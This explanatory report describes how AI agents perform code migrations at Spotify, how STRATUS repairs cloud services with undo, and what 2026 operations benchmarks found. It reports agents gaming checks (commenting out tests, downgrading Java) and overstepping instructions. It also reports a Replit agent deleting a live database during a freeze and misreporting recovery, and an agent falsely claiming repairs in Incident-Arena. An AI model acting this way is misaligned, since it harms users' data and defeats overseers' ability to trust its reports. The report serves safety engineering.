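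In 2025, Spotify began replacing these scripts with an agent, Honk, and left the rest of Fleetshift as it was. An engineer, often from the team that owns the library, writes the instructions and chooses the target repositories, so a person does most of the planning. Fleetshift, which is ordinary software, schedules the jobs, tracks them and opens the pull requests. Honk edits one repository per session, which avoids the merge conflicts between sessions that slowed Cursor's agents.

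The same instructions have to work in every repository. The second part of *Background Coding Agents*, a series by Spotify's engineers, advises colleagues to describe the end state, include a few code examples and ask for one change at a time. It also advises them to say when the agent should do nothing, because otherwise Honk may try to use a feature that a component's older version of Java doesn't have. The engineers wrote in November 2025 that they had developed their prompts by trial and error and had no structured way to compare them.

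People also do the replanning. ZenML's *Autonomous Codebase Migration at Scale Using LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), a summary of a talk by Spotify engineers, gives the example of two libraries that conflict in 50 repositories. The engineer adds an example of the solution to the prompt and reruns only the sessions that failed. A mistake in the instructions can spoil hundreds of components, which a single correction can then repair.

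### Checks before a pull request opens

The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes how Honk checks its work. Honk has a single tool for this, which selects verifiers based on the files in the repository. For example, if the tool finds `pom.xml`, the settings file for the Java build program Maven, it runs the Maven verifier. Verifiers check the code's formatting, build it and run its tests. Honk doesn't need information about which build program a component uses, so engineers don't have to explain thousands of different configurations in the prompt.

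The verifiers also shorten their output. A failed Maven build can produce a huge amount of mostly irrelevant text, which would crowd out the instructions in the model's limited context window. At first, many verifiers used text patterns to pick out the important errors and returned only a short message when a check passed. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Spotify found these patterns too hard to maintain across so many build systems and later had a model summarise the failures. The summary may omit a useful detail, but whether the code passes still depends on the build itself.

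Honk can call the verification tool at any point in its work. When Honk tries to finish, the system runs all the relevant verifiers again. If any fail, the system doesn't open a pull request and sends an error message to the engineer who started the job. Spotify also runs the verifiers before Honk changes anything, because engineers had wasted time investigating failures in repositories that were already broken.

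Honk works in a container, an isolated environment with few programs and almost no access to other systems. In the 2025 version, it could read and edit the relevant code, run the verifiers and use a short list of approved commands. It couldn't push code to the shared repository, search other code or look up documentation. Separate software pushed the changes and communicated with people on Slack. Spotify imposed these restrictions mainly to make Honk more predictable, since every extra tool adds a way for a session to go wrong. They also limit the damage a bad session can do.

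The isolated container prevented some checks because it ran Linux, which can't build iPhone apps, and lacked the credentials that some tests needed. Engineers first skipped those tests, which left parts of the change unchecked, then moved verification to Spotify's existing CI systems. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that Honk now pushes its work to a separate branch, CI builds and tests it there, and a pull request opens only after everything passes. The tests can use the necessary credentials without Honk having them. Spotify has since relaxed another limit by letting users of Honk's second version give it additional tools, including any of the company's internal ones.

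### The judge and its vetoes

The program checks encouraged Honk to make builds pass, and it sometimes did so in the wrong way. Early agents commented out failing tests or moved a project to an older version of Java. Some also reorganised code they hadn't been asked to change. A test suite can't detect that one of its own tests has been removed, and a build can pass despite unrequested edits.

Spotify therefore added a judge, a model that ran after all the other verifiers. It received the original instructions and the diff, a list of the lines the agent had added and removed, which makes a deleted test easy to see. Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and Honk corrected its work in half of those. The most common reason for a veto was a change that went beyond the instructions. But Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, for instance by testing it on changes known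 to be right or wrong.

In 1,000 sessions, the judge would pass 750 changes at once and veto 250. Honk would correct 125 of the vetoed ones, so 875 changes would go forward and 125 sessions would end without an acceptable result. These numbers don't show how often the judge was right. Suppose that 200 of the original 1,000 changes were wrong. Two very different judges could produce the same 250 vetoes:

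| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes vetoed | 190 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Right changes vetoed | 60 of 800 | 150 of 800 |
| Total vetoes | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong changes passed | 10 | 100 |

Approval by judge A multiplies the odds that a change is right by 18.5, and approval by judge B by only 1.6. The recovery rate doesn't show which is closer to Spotify's judge, because an agent can also satisfy a mistaken judge by removing something useful. Engineers could find out by carefully checking 100 of the changes that passed on the first try. They would expect to find about one wrong change if Spotify's judge is like A and 13 if it is like B.

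By March 2026, Spotify had removed its judge, as Cursor had. InfoQ reports that engineers found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. As models improved, verification steps in the prompt were enough. Gustavsson also told Anthropic that better models had made the judge unnecessary, but he said it had been very important at first. As he remembers it, the judge raised the success rate of pull requests from 20–30% to 80%.

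The reported veto rate is too low to explain that rise. If 300 of 1,000 changes were right at the start, all 250 vetoes hit wrong changes, and Honk fixed half of those changes, only 425 (49%) of the 875 changes that went forward would be right. The judge must have vetoed far more changes in its early days, or other improvements must have contributed.

Even so, the judge could have been useful early on and become a hindrance as Honk improved. In the table, judge B blocks three right changes for every two wrong ones. If Honk improved until 950 of 1,000 changes were right, and judge B's error rates stayed the same, it would block 178 right changes and 25 wrong ones, or about seven to one. Neither InfoQ nor Gustavsson gives an error rate for Honk's work since Spotify removed the judge, so it's unclear how many wrong changes the judge would still have caught.

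### Three failures and their costs

Spotify distinguishes three ways a session can fail. In the mildest, Honk produces no pull request, so the component keeps running its old code and, at worst, an engineer has to make the change by hand. Spotify can tolerate a small number of these failures.

A pull request that fails CI creates more work because an engineer, who may know nothing about the migration, must read the half-finished code and decide whether to repair it or throw it away.

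The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong. A reviewer can easily miss one bad change among thousands of similar ones, and once merged, it can break a service that customers use. Such failures also make engineers less willing to trust the next migration.

Blocking a pull request when a verifier fails turns the second kind of failure into the first, a missing pull request. The judge was meant to do the same for the third kind. Rejecting a correct change also results in a missing pull request, so Spotify could tolerate some false rejects. But if 125 of every 1,000 sessions end without a pull request, people would have to finish hundreds of changes in a migration across thousands of components.

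One migration passed both the build and the judge but contained a serious fault, according to ZenML. Honk's code created a new client stub, an object through which one program calls another, for every call instead of creating one and reusing it. Each stub opened its own pool of network connections, which could have overwhelmed the service it called under heavy traffic. The code followed the instructions and gave the right answers, so a test would have had to count connections or simulate heavy use to catch the fault.

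### Results in 2026

Spotify reported that by November 2025 its agents had produced more than 1,500 merged pull requests, with time savings of 60–90% compared with writing the changes by hand. The company now sells Fleetshift and Honk, so it has an interest in reporting good results, but it has also described a migration that went only partly as planned.

In late 2025, a Spotify team needed to retire two widely used datasets. About 1,800 data pipelines, programs that process data on a schedule, read from them directly. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* explains that these pipelines used three frameworks. Two of them, dbt and BigQuery Runner, are based on the database language SQL, and teams across the company used them in much the same way. The third, Scio, gives programmers more freedom, and its pipelines varied too much for the team to write manageable instructions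 for them all, so it left them out.

Even the standard pipelines needed careful instructions. The team first had Claude adapt a migration guide written for people, but the adapted guide didn't specify which new field replaced each old one, so Honk guessed, often wrongly. Its work improved once the team listed every replacement in tables. Some replacements depended on what a pipeline's owners used the data for, so the team told Honk to leave those fields unchanged and add a comment with a link to the guide.

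The dbt and BigQuery Runner repositories rarely had tests that ran during a build, so Honk couldn't check and correct its changes, and the owning teams had to test each pull request by hand. Scio pipelines more often had such tests. Neither group had both the tests Honk needed to check its work in each component and code similar enough for one set of instructions.

The team completed 240 automated pull requests and estimates that this saved ten engineering weeks. But it also estimated that migrating all 1,800 pipelines by hand, including the Scio ones it left out, would take ten weeks. Ten 40-hour weeks divided among 240 pull requests is 100 minutes each. If the estimated saving doesn't already subtract the time owners spent on manual testing, that testing could have used up much of it.

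Honk's total output has grown much faster. InfoQ reports that it reached 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days by March 2026. Six months earlier, the same number had taken three months. The rate rose about ninefold, but ZenML notes that the newer figure covers Honk as a general coding agent. Engineers had begun asking it for many kinds of changes from Slack, so migrations may have sped up by much less.

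Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) has the clearest migration result. It reports that the latest Java migration across Spotify's backend services took three days, compared with the weeks or months that hundreds of teams once needed. However, Spotify's scripts had already brought new framework versions to 70% of backend services within a week, so Honk probably helped most with the other 30%, where scripts failed. Spotify doesn't say how many services the Java migration covered or how many needed manual work.

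Backend services were good candidates because most of them use the same technologies and similar designs. Spotify says its agents do measurably worse in more fragmented code, though it doesn't publish the measurements. This is partly because a model copies patterns from nearby code, and inconsistent code gives it conflicting examples. Varied components also need longer instructions, such as separate rules for Java 11 and Java 17, and reviewers have to consider all those cases.

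Unfinished migrations make components more varied. If four migrations each stop partway and leave both the old and the new method in use, a component can use any of 16 combinations of methods. Spotify therefore uses Honk to finish old migrations, starting with those that will simplify later ones. Groups of senior engineers choose the preferred technologies, and automatic checks called linters flag code that departs from them. When Claude uses a discouraged pattern, the linter's message lets it correct itself immediately. These checks enforce the company's standards even where a component has few tests, but they can't show that the component works.

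### Review and automatic merging

Fleetshift has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance pull requests, most of them without human review. The total includes years of simple scripted changes, such as raising a version number, so it is weak evidence of how people handle Honk's work. In 2022, before Honk existed, Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests. It merged 77% automatically and people merged another 11%.

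For these changes, the person who writes the migration decides whether to allow automatic merging. The change must pass all the component's tests, and the most critical repositories have extra checks. Owners can opt out if they give a reason, but by 2023 they had done so for only about 50 of Spotify's thousands of repositories. Gustavsson says some teams had been careless about automated tests because they could read every pull request. Once changes began to merge without their review, those teams had to write better tests, which Honk now relies on too.

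People have reviewed Honk's changes more closely. In 2025, reviewers read them before passing them to the teams that owned the code, partly so that those teams wouldn't lose patience with bad pull requests. In the commercial product, according to Spotify's *Fleetshift Guides*, an engineer can read the diff before creating a pull request, then merges the pull request in GitHub.

Spotify has since reduced this work for the owners by sometimes letting the engineer in charge of a migration approve its pull requests, which the owners can still see. The engineer knows the migration well, but may also have written the instructions, and would then be likely to overlook any misunderstanding in them. An independent reviewer could catch such a mistake by reading a few of the pull requests, since it would probably appear in most of them. An error that Honk makes in one unusual component is harder to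 find this way.

Spotify was considering merging documentation changes automatically in March 2026, according to InfoQ. In May, Gustavsson said the company already approved some pull requests automatically when it judged them safe enough, according to Sozai's transcript of his talk, *Coding is no longer the constraint*. He didn't say what share of Honk's changes this covered. By then, engineers were opening pull requests 76% more often, and one of their most frequent complaints was having too many to review.

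Tests before a merge can't catch everything, so Spotify also monitors changes afterwards. A program called Firewatch links failed deployments and pipeline runs to recent automatic merges, and alerts the author of a change if too many fail. For riskier changes, Fleetshift divides the components into groups, usually with the least critical first. It moves to the next group only when enough components in the earlier ones have run successfully. This limits the spread of a fault that makes components crash, but Spotify notes that a bad change can also corrupt data without causing a visible failure.

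In 2026, an automated library upgrade passed all of Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* doesn't say whether Honk or a script made the change. Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards and scheduling automated changes for the owning teams' working hours. It had described the same schedule in 2023 as a rule for automatic merges, so the rule either had lapsed or didn't cover every change. Spotify is also expanding its ability to roll components back to an earlier version when the checks miss a fault.

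## STRATUS, which repairs cloud services and undoes failed repairs

STRATUS is a research system that repairs cloud services without human help. If any repair makes the service worse, STRATUS undoes it. In *STRATUS*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the system can't leave a service in a worse state than it found it.

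### Changing a service while people use it

A coding agent can usually test its work on a copy of the code, but an operations agent changes a service that customers are using. It can rehearse some commands, but it can often learn whether a repair works only by carrying it out and watching the service. A bad repair can therefore do harm before the verifier rejects it.

Operations work includes detection (noticing that something has failed), diagnosis (finding the faulty part and the cause), and mitigation (restoring the service). Mitigation doesn't always need a full diagnosis. If a machine keeps failing, engineers can move its programs to a healthy machine and find out later what broke.

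STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent looks for signs of failure in logs and other records, and the diagnosis agent searches for the cause. Both have read-only access. The mitigation agent plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them, so it is both planner and executor. The undo agent reverses the commands if the repair fails. An ordinary program controls which agent runs next.

The agents work on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines. An engineer declares a desired state, such as three copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system until it matches. This makes many changes easy to undo, because STRATUS can save the old declaration and reapply it later. It keeps a list of its changes and reverses them one by one, starting with the latest.

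STRATUS rejects commands that it identifies as irreversible, such as deleting a namespace, which holds all the parts of an application. It changes some others so that they can be undone, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Where Kubernetes allows, it also simulates a command before running it.

### A repair as a transaction

To tell whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

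μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a promised response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each kind of problem matters. If the whole system is down, its severity is infinite.

The paper doesn't give values for the weights. Suppose an alert counts 1, a broken guarantee 2 and an unhealthy machine 3. A service with four alerts, one broken guarantee and two unhealthy machines would have a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

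STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run the repair, using at most 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if the system is running and its severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, undo them all.

Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after finding that agents' success rates levelled off at about 15 steps. They illustrate the rule with these examples:

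| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept |
| Stop a program, update it and start three copies | 15, 22, 11 | Kept |
| Take the same steps with a faulty update | 15, 24, 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 at first, because the programs have to stop before they can start elsewhere. If STRATUS judged each command separately, it would reject this repair halfway through. Both updates begin by stopping every copy of the program, so severity jumps whether the new version is good or bad. STRATUS can tell the good update from the bad one only after the new copies start.

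### What the proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that after the detection agent first finds a failure, the severity visible to the other agents never rises above its initial level. Reading the system doesn't change the severity. If STRATUS keeps a repair, the new severity is no higher than the old one. If it undoes a repair, the system returns to its earlier state and severity.

The argument assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system and that undo restores the recorded state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first with a lock that only one of the mitigation and undo agents can hold at a time. Chen and colleagues also list the limit on commands as an assumption. This limit keeps repairs short, but the inequality would hold without it.

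The guarantee covers only "visible" states, meaning those that other agents see between repairs. Customers also experience the states during a repair. In the faulty update, they would experience severity 24 and then 30 until the undo finished. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap this harm, since a single command can stop an entire service.

The proof also assumes that severity changes only when STRATUS acts. On a live service, the original fault can spread while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, or a rush of customers can overload the remaining machines. Severity could then rise above b even if STRATUS followed its rule.

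Because STRATUS adds the three kinds of problem together, it can keep a repair that reduces one kind but adds another. With the weights above, a repair that clears four alerts but breaks a service guarantee lowers severity by two, so STRATUS would keep it. Rajasekaran avoided this in his application builder by setting a minimum for each score.

### A hotel site with new, empty disks

The paper's appendix details one repair from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates faults in simulated cloud services. A hotel booking application had lost its storage classes, the settings Kubernetes uses to provide disk space. The application's six databases couldn't start, and all 117 test requests failed.

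On its first attempt, the mitigation agent created one of the missing storage classes but set it to use Amazon's disk service, which wasn't available on the test machines. The databases stayed down. The undo agent then deleted the new storage class.

The later fix depended on that undo. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk service of an existing storage class, so the faulty class would have blocked a correct one with the same name. But because the faulty class was unused, it probably wouldn't have raised severity, in which case the formal rule would have allowed it to stay in place. In practice, STRATUS is stricter than this rule. It undoes the whole attempt when its final checks show that the problem remains, then starts again from the original fault.

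On the second attempt, the mitigation agent looked up which disk services the machines had and created all six storage classes correctly. Some databases were still down when it finished, so an immediate check would have wrongly rejected the repair, but after a five-minute wait every request succeeded.

STRATUS's final checks test whether the alerts have cleared, user requests succeed, and programs and disks are healthy. Using several checks helps. In another AIOpsLab problem, for example, every program appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed because one service was running the wrong program file.

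None of these checks examines the data. In the hotel repair, Kubernetes connected the databases to newly created disks, which start out empty. A real hotel site could have come back online without its existing bookings and still passed every check. The fault hadn't deleted the old disks, so an engineer could have recovered the bookings, but only after someone noticed they were missing. By then, customers might have made new bookings, and the engineer would have had to combine the two sets.

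### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database of business records during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

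Lemkin's team had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But this freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it. The team also hadn't realised that the application used a single database for development and live data. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on the live records.

STRATUS's severity rule might not have caught this. An empty database can answer requests quickly and without errors, and the machine it runs on stays healthy, so severity wouldn't have risen unless someone had set up an alert for missing records. STRATUS's ban on commands that it can't undo protects better, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

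After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, but he did. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes, but SaaStr says the agent didn't have access to the relevant documentation. An undo mechanism is therefore safer if it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what is possible. STRATUS's undo agent works backwards through a recorded list, so it has little to decide.

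Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's current documentation says that for most applications the agent can inspect live data only through a read-only copy. STRATUS places the same restriction on its detection and diagnosis agents. Unlike a written instruction, this restriction doesn't depend on the model following it.

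Backups need similar protection. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so one command deleted both. PocketOS initially had to rebuild what it could by hand.

### When exact undo is impossible

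*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first requirement without meeting the others. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

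Even when all three hold, restoring an earlier state can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased the other writer's change. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file preserved later changes to paragraphs the agent had not edited. When the agent and the other writer had edited the same passage, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

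STRATUS lowers this risk by restoring only the objects it changed. But an engineer might raise a program from three copies to ten during a repair because traffic is growing. If STRATUS has also changed that program's settings, undoing that change could return the program to three copies. The lock wouldn't prevent this, because it controls only STRATUS's agents.

Many of the tools that agents use have outside effects. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, such as those for sending messages or changing databases. They placed 203 above the lowest-risk class, including 115 in the class that is hardest to reverse. These are draft labels made with AI assistance, and they may understate how hard the tools' actions are to reverse. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than their draft labels indicated.

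When an agent cannot undo an action, it can sometimes compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can itself fail. It also warns that an agent restored from a saved state may repeat external actions it has already taken, unless the system keeps a separate record of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

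### When an agent can't tell what happened

An agent has to determine whether an action took effect before it can undo or repeat it. For example, an agent might charge a customer $1,200 and lose the connection before the payment service replies. Trying again would charge the customer twice if the first charge went through, while doing nothing would leave the bill unpaid if it didn't.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such faults. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and measured how often agents recovered on tasks they could complete without one. This separates poor recovery from an inability to do the task. A recovery counted only if the agent reached the goal without repeating or omitting any outside effect.

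Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal runs on 12 tasks. When the confirmation of a change was lost and the software simply retried, they recovered in only 21% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Retrying duplicated an effect in 58% of all runs with a fault. Two much smaller open models recovered in 43%, so the more capable models didn't recover better here. The study didn't include the strongest current models. The retry policy was part of the surrounding software, so these figures reflect the system's design as much as the models.

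The moment of the fault made a large difference. Sah and colleagues compared three moments on four of the tasks, using the same two commercial models:

| When the fault occurred | Recovery with simple retries | Recovery when the system checked before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

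If nothing has changed yet, the system can safely retry an operation without a check. If the change is complete, a check can show that it doesn't need to be repeated. A half-finished change is harder to handle. The 26% came entirely from one task, in which the system could detect that a new version of a service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In a task that used the version-control program Git, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

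The most effective remedy was to give each request a unique label and have every service use it to detect and ignore repeats. Adding labels alone raised the commercial models' recovery after a lost confirmation only from 21% to 33%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise the labels, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures occurred because a model returned an empty or invalid answer before using any tool.

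Kubernetes gives STRATUS similar protection for many of its commands. If STRATUS repeats a request for three copies of a program, Kubernetes still runs only three. Repeating a payment request can cause a second payment, so a system that used STRATUS's transactions for billing or email would need the receiving services to recognise repeated requests. Even then, it couldn't take back an email that someone had read.

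### What STRATUS achieved with the models of 2024

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 mitigation problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, another benchmark of simulated failures. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. The scores are now outdated, and the 2026 tests are a better guide to what operations agents can do. The comparisons between versions of STRATUS are still useful because they show what retries and undo contributed.

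| Model | STRATUS, AIOpsLab | Best other agent, AIOpsLab | STRATUS, ITBench | Other agent, ITBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 7.7% | 19.4% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best other agent in every available comparison. On AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, however, its lead was only three problems, nine to six. Its score there also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. STRATUS scored 69.2% at a temperature of zero and between 33.3% and 56.4% at four higher settings.

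The advantage came from trying again. STRATUS could retry up to nine times, while the other agents had no safe way to retry. Removing parts of the GPT-4o version gave these results:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

With a single attempt, STRATUS solved two AIOpsLab problems, fewer than the best other agent. Retries without undo raised the total to three, and adding undo raised it to nine. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse state, and later attempts rarely succeeded from there. The hotel repair fits this explanation, because the faulty storage class would have blocked the correct one.

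The extra attempts took time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four minutes and $0.21 for the best other agent. The difference in cost is trivial, but each extra minute can prolong an outage on a live service.

Undo made no difference to STRATUS's score on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the affected programs, because the tool that had created the fault didn't recognise them afterwards. These restarts left little to undo, and they counted as successes because ITBench scores a repair mainly by whether the alerts have gone. A restart wouldn't fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

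Detection scores could also mislead. With GPT-4o, STRATUS gave the right answer on 29 of AIOpsLab's 32 detection problems. The three it got wrong were the only ones without a fault, so a program that always reported a fault would have scored the same 90.6%. In production, where services are healthy most of the time, such a detector would keep sending the mitigation agent to repair working services. The severity rule would undo any change that set off an alert, but not one that deleted data without setting one off.

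All these results come from simulated services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's transactions among several promising safeguards for agents, but notes that the evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

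## How well operations agents did in the tests of 2026

STRATUS got its results with models from 2024, on benchmarks that a simple restart could sometimes satisfy. Four benchmarks published in 2026 put newer models through harder failures. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, asked agents to diagnose and repair live applications. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis alone, using recorded data. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, kept agents on duty while dozens of faults came and went, and Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, checked whether repairs survived a restart. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.)

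| Benchmark | Simulated system | Faults | Agents | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Live demonstration applications, such as a hotel site and a social network | 90 problems, from wrong settings to failing disks | STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 | 78.5% repaired, 60.7% both diagnosed and repaired |
| ITBench-AA | Recorded snapshots of Kubernetes incidents | 59 incidents | Many models in one agent program | 56.2%, diagnosis only |
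| SRE-Marathon | Three live applications with 11 to 41 services | About 60 per run, from a catalogue of 700 | Ten methods, nine of them with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 points out of 100, at most 2.4% of faults repaired |
| Incident-Arena | Workplace chat, business management and online shop applications | 20 tasks, each with one to three causes | Ten models in coding-agent programs | 59% of trials passed |

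These results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks or the agents. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models, because operations teams handle many alerts every day.

On ITBench-AA, an answer scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the components it names that were root causes, so an answer that names the only root cause and one other component scores 50%. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

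### One incident from alert to final check

SRE-Marathon runs each agent every two minutes, gives it the full history of alerts, and allows it 110 seconds to work. At minute 62 of one run, while four other faults were active, the benchmark gave the checkout service of an online shop a bad image tag, which names the wrong packaged version of the program.

The agent on duty was Keep-agent, which combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call each time it wakes. It grouped the alerts about the checkout service, identified the service and the bad image as the cause, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The benchmark's probe of the service passed by minute 70 and was still passing at minute 72, when the benchmark removed the fault, so the repair counted.

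In another run, Claude Code faced the same kind of fault and also found the affected service. It then made two configuration changes that didn't help and tried a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect.

Keep-agent's success was rare. Across all methods and models, agents faced more than 3,000 faults and took only three from alert to verified repair.

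### When a service counts as repaired

An alert only checks a measurement against a rule, so it can clear while the service is still broken. One of SRE-Marathon's alerts, for example, fires when more than 10% of requests fail for a minute, provided enough requests are arriving. It would clear if failures fell to 9%, or if an agent blocked all traffic, since too few requests would then arrive for the rule to apply. Sending real requests and checking the answers gives much stronger evidence that the service works, because a service that rejects customers' requests fails that check.

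SREGym tests whether the fault has gone and whether user requests succeed, without relying on alerts. Incident-Arena tests more, using two sets of checks that the agent can't see. After the agent stops, the outcome checks send fresh traffic for three minutes and measure errors, delays and completed requests. The safety checks restart the affected service or repeat the fault's trigger. They also confirm that the data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

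A repair can pass at first and fail later for several reasons. An agent may change a setting in the running program but not in the file that the program reads when it starts, so the next restart brings the old value back. A fault may also have a recurring trigger, such as a maintenance job that blocks the database every minute. Between triggers, the service looks healthy even if the agent has fixed nothing.

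Of Incident-Arena's 3,000 trials, 2,129 passed the outcome checks, but 990 of those failed the safety checks. A verifier that tested only whether the service was working would have passed all 990. (The paper's failure counts don't fully agree with one another, so the shares are approximate.)

Fu and colleagues also built a version of one task that no agent could repair, because a hidden process put the fault back about once a second. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had made a test entry in the database just before the fault returned. The outcome checks rejected all 11. On the normal version of the task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

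Incident-Arena's checks may also reject some good repairs. A service with a long queue of delayed work can need more than three minutes to recover, and the hotel site that STRATUS repaired needed a five-minute wait. Fu and colleagues confirmed for every task that one scripted repair passes and that doing nothing fails, but this doesn't show that other valid repairs pass. Yin and colleagues found the same gap in verifiers written by models.

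### Wrong diagnoses

The agents tested in SREGym often settled on the first plausible problem they found. In one case, an online shop had lost a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS blamed a different component with a low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the monitoring software, and neither looked at the broken component. Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with added noise, which consisted of brief, harmless disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts. Every agent's diagnoses got worse, partly because some agents found evidence of the real fault but ignored it while investigating the noise.

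Agents found faults below the application especially hard to diagnose. In nine runs where a failing disk kept returning read errors, no agent identified the disk as the cause. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application, and never suggested the standard disk checks.

SREGym also includes metastable failures, in which a brief shock leaves a system stuck in a bad state. In one problem, requests to a busy hotel site time out after 50 milliseconds and are retried up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out together, and their retries keep the site overloaded after the burst ends. Each metastable problem combines a fault in the application with a hidden limit on its resources, and no agent ever identified both.

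Agents sometimes repaired a service without understanding the failure. After a correct diagnosis, they repaired it in 68–89% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. They also repaired it in 22–62% of runs after a wrong diagnosis, because a familiar remedy worked by chance or because the fault persisted and they tried something else. A repair is weak evidence that the agent's explanation is right. An engineer who records that explanation as the cause may leave the real weakness unfixed.

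SREGym uses a model to judge each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the agent needs seven favourable answers to pass. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the poor results.

### Overlapping faults and faulty releases

SRE-Marathon averaged about six active faults at a time, with a peak of 10 or 11. As a result, 39%, 47% and 76% of alerts in the three applications could have come from more than one active fault. An agent also has to decide which fault to handle first, and if the system recovers after the agent's repair, a different change may have caused the recovery.

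New releases introduced some of the faults. Tian and colleagues wrote plausible code changes that each hid a defect, such as a price check that reads only the whole-number part and so rejects any price under a dollar. Each change passed the service's existing unit tests before the benchmark deployed it. Spotify considers such changes its most serious kind of migration failure, and they are common in practice. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of severe incidents.

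When a program's code has a defect, the agent has to roll back the release, change a setting or write a fix, because restarting the program doesn't remove the defect. A fix must go through a new build before it reaches users. A list of recent changes can point to the cause, but when several releases overlap, it contains several possible causes.

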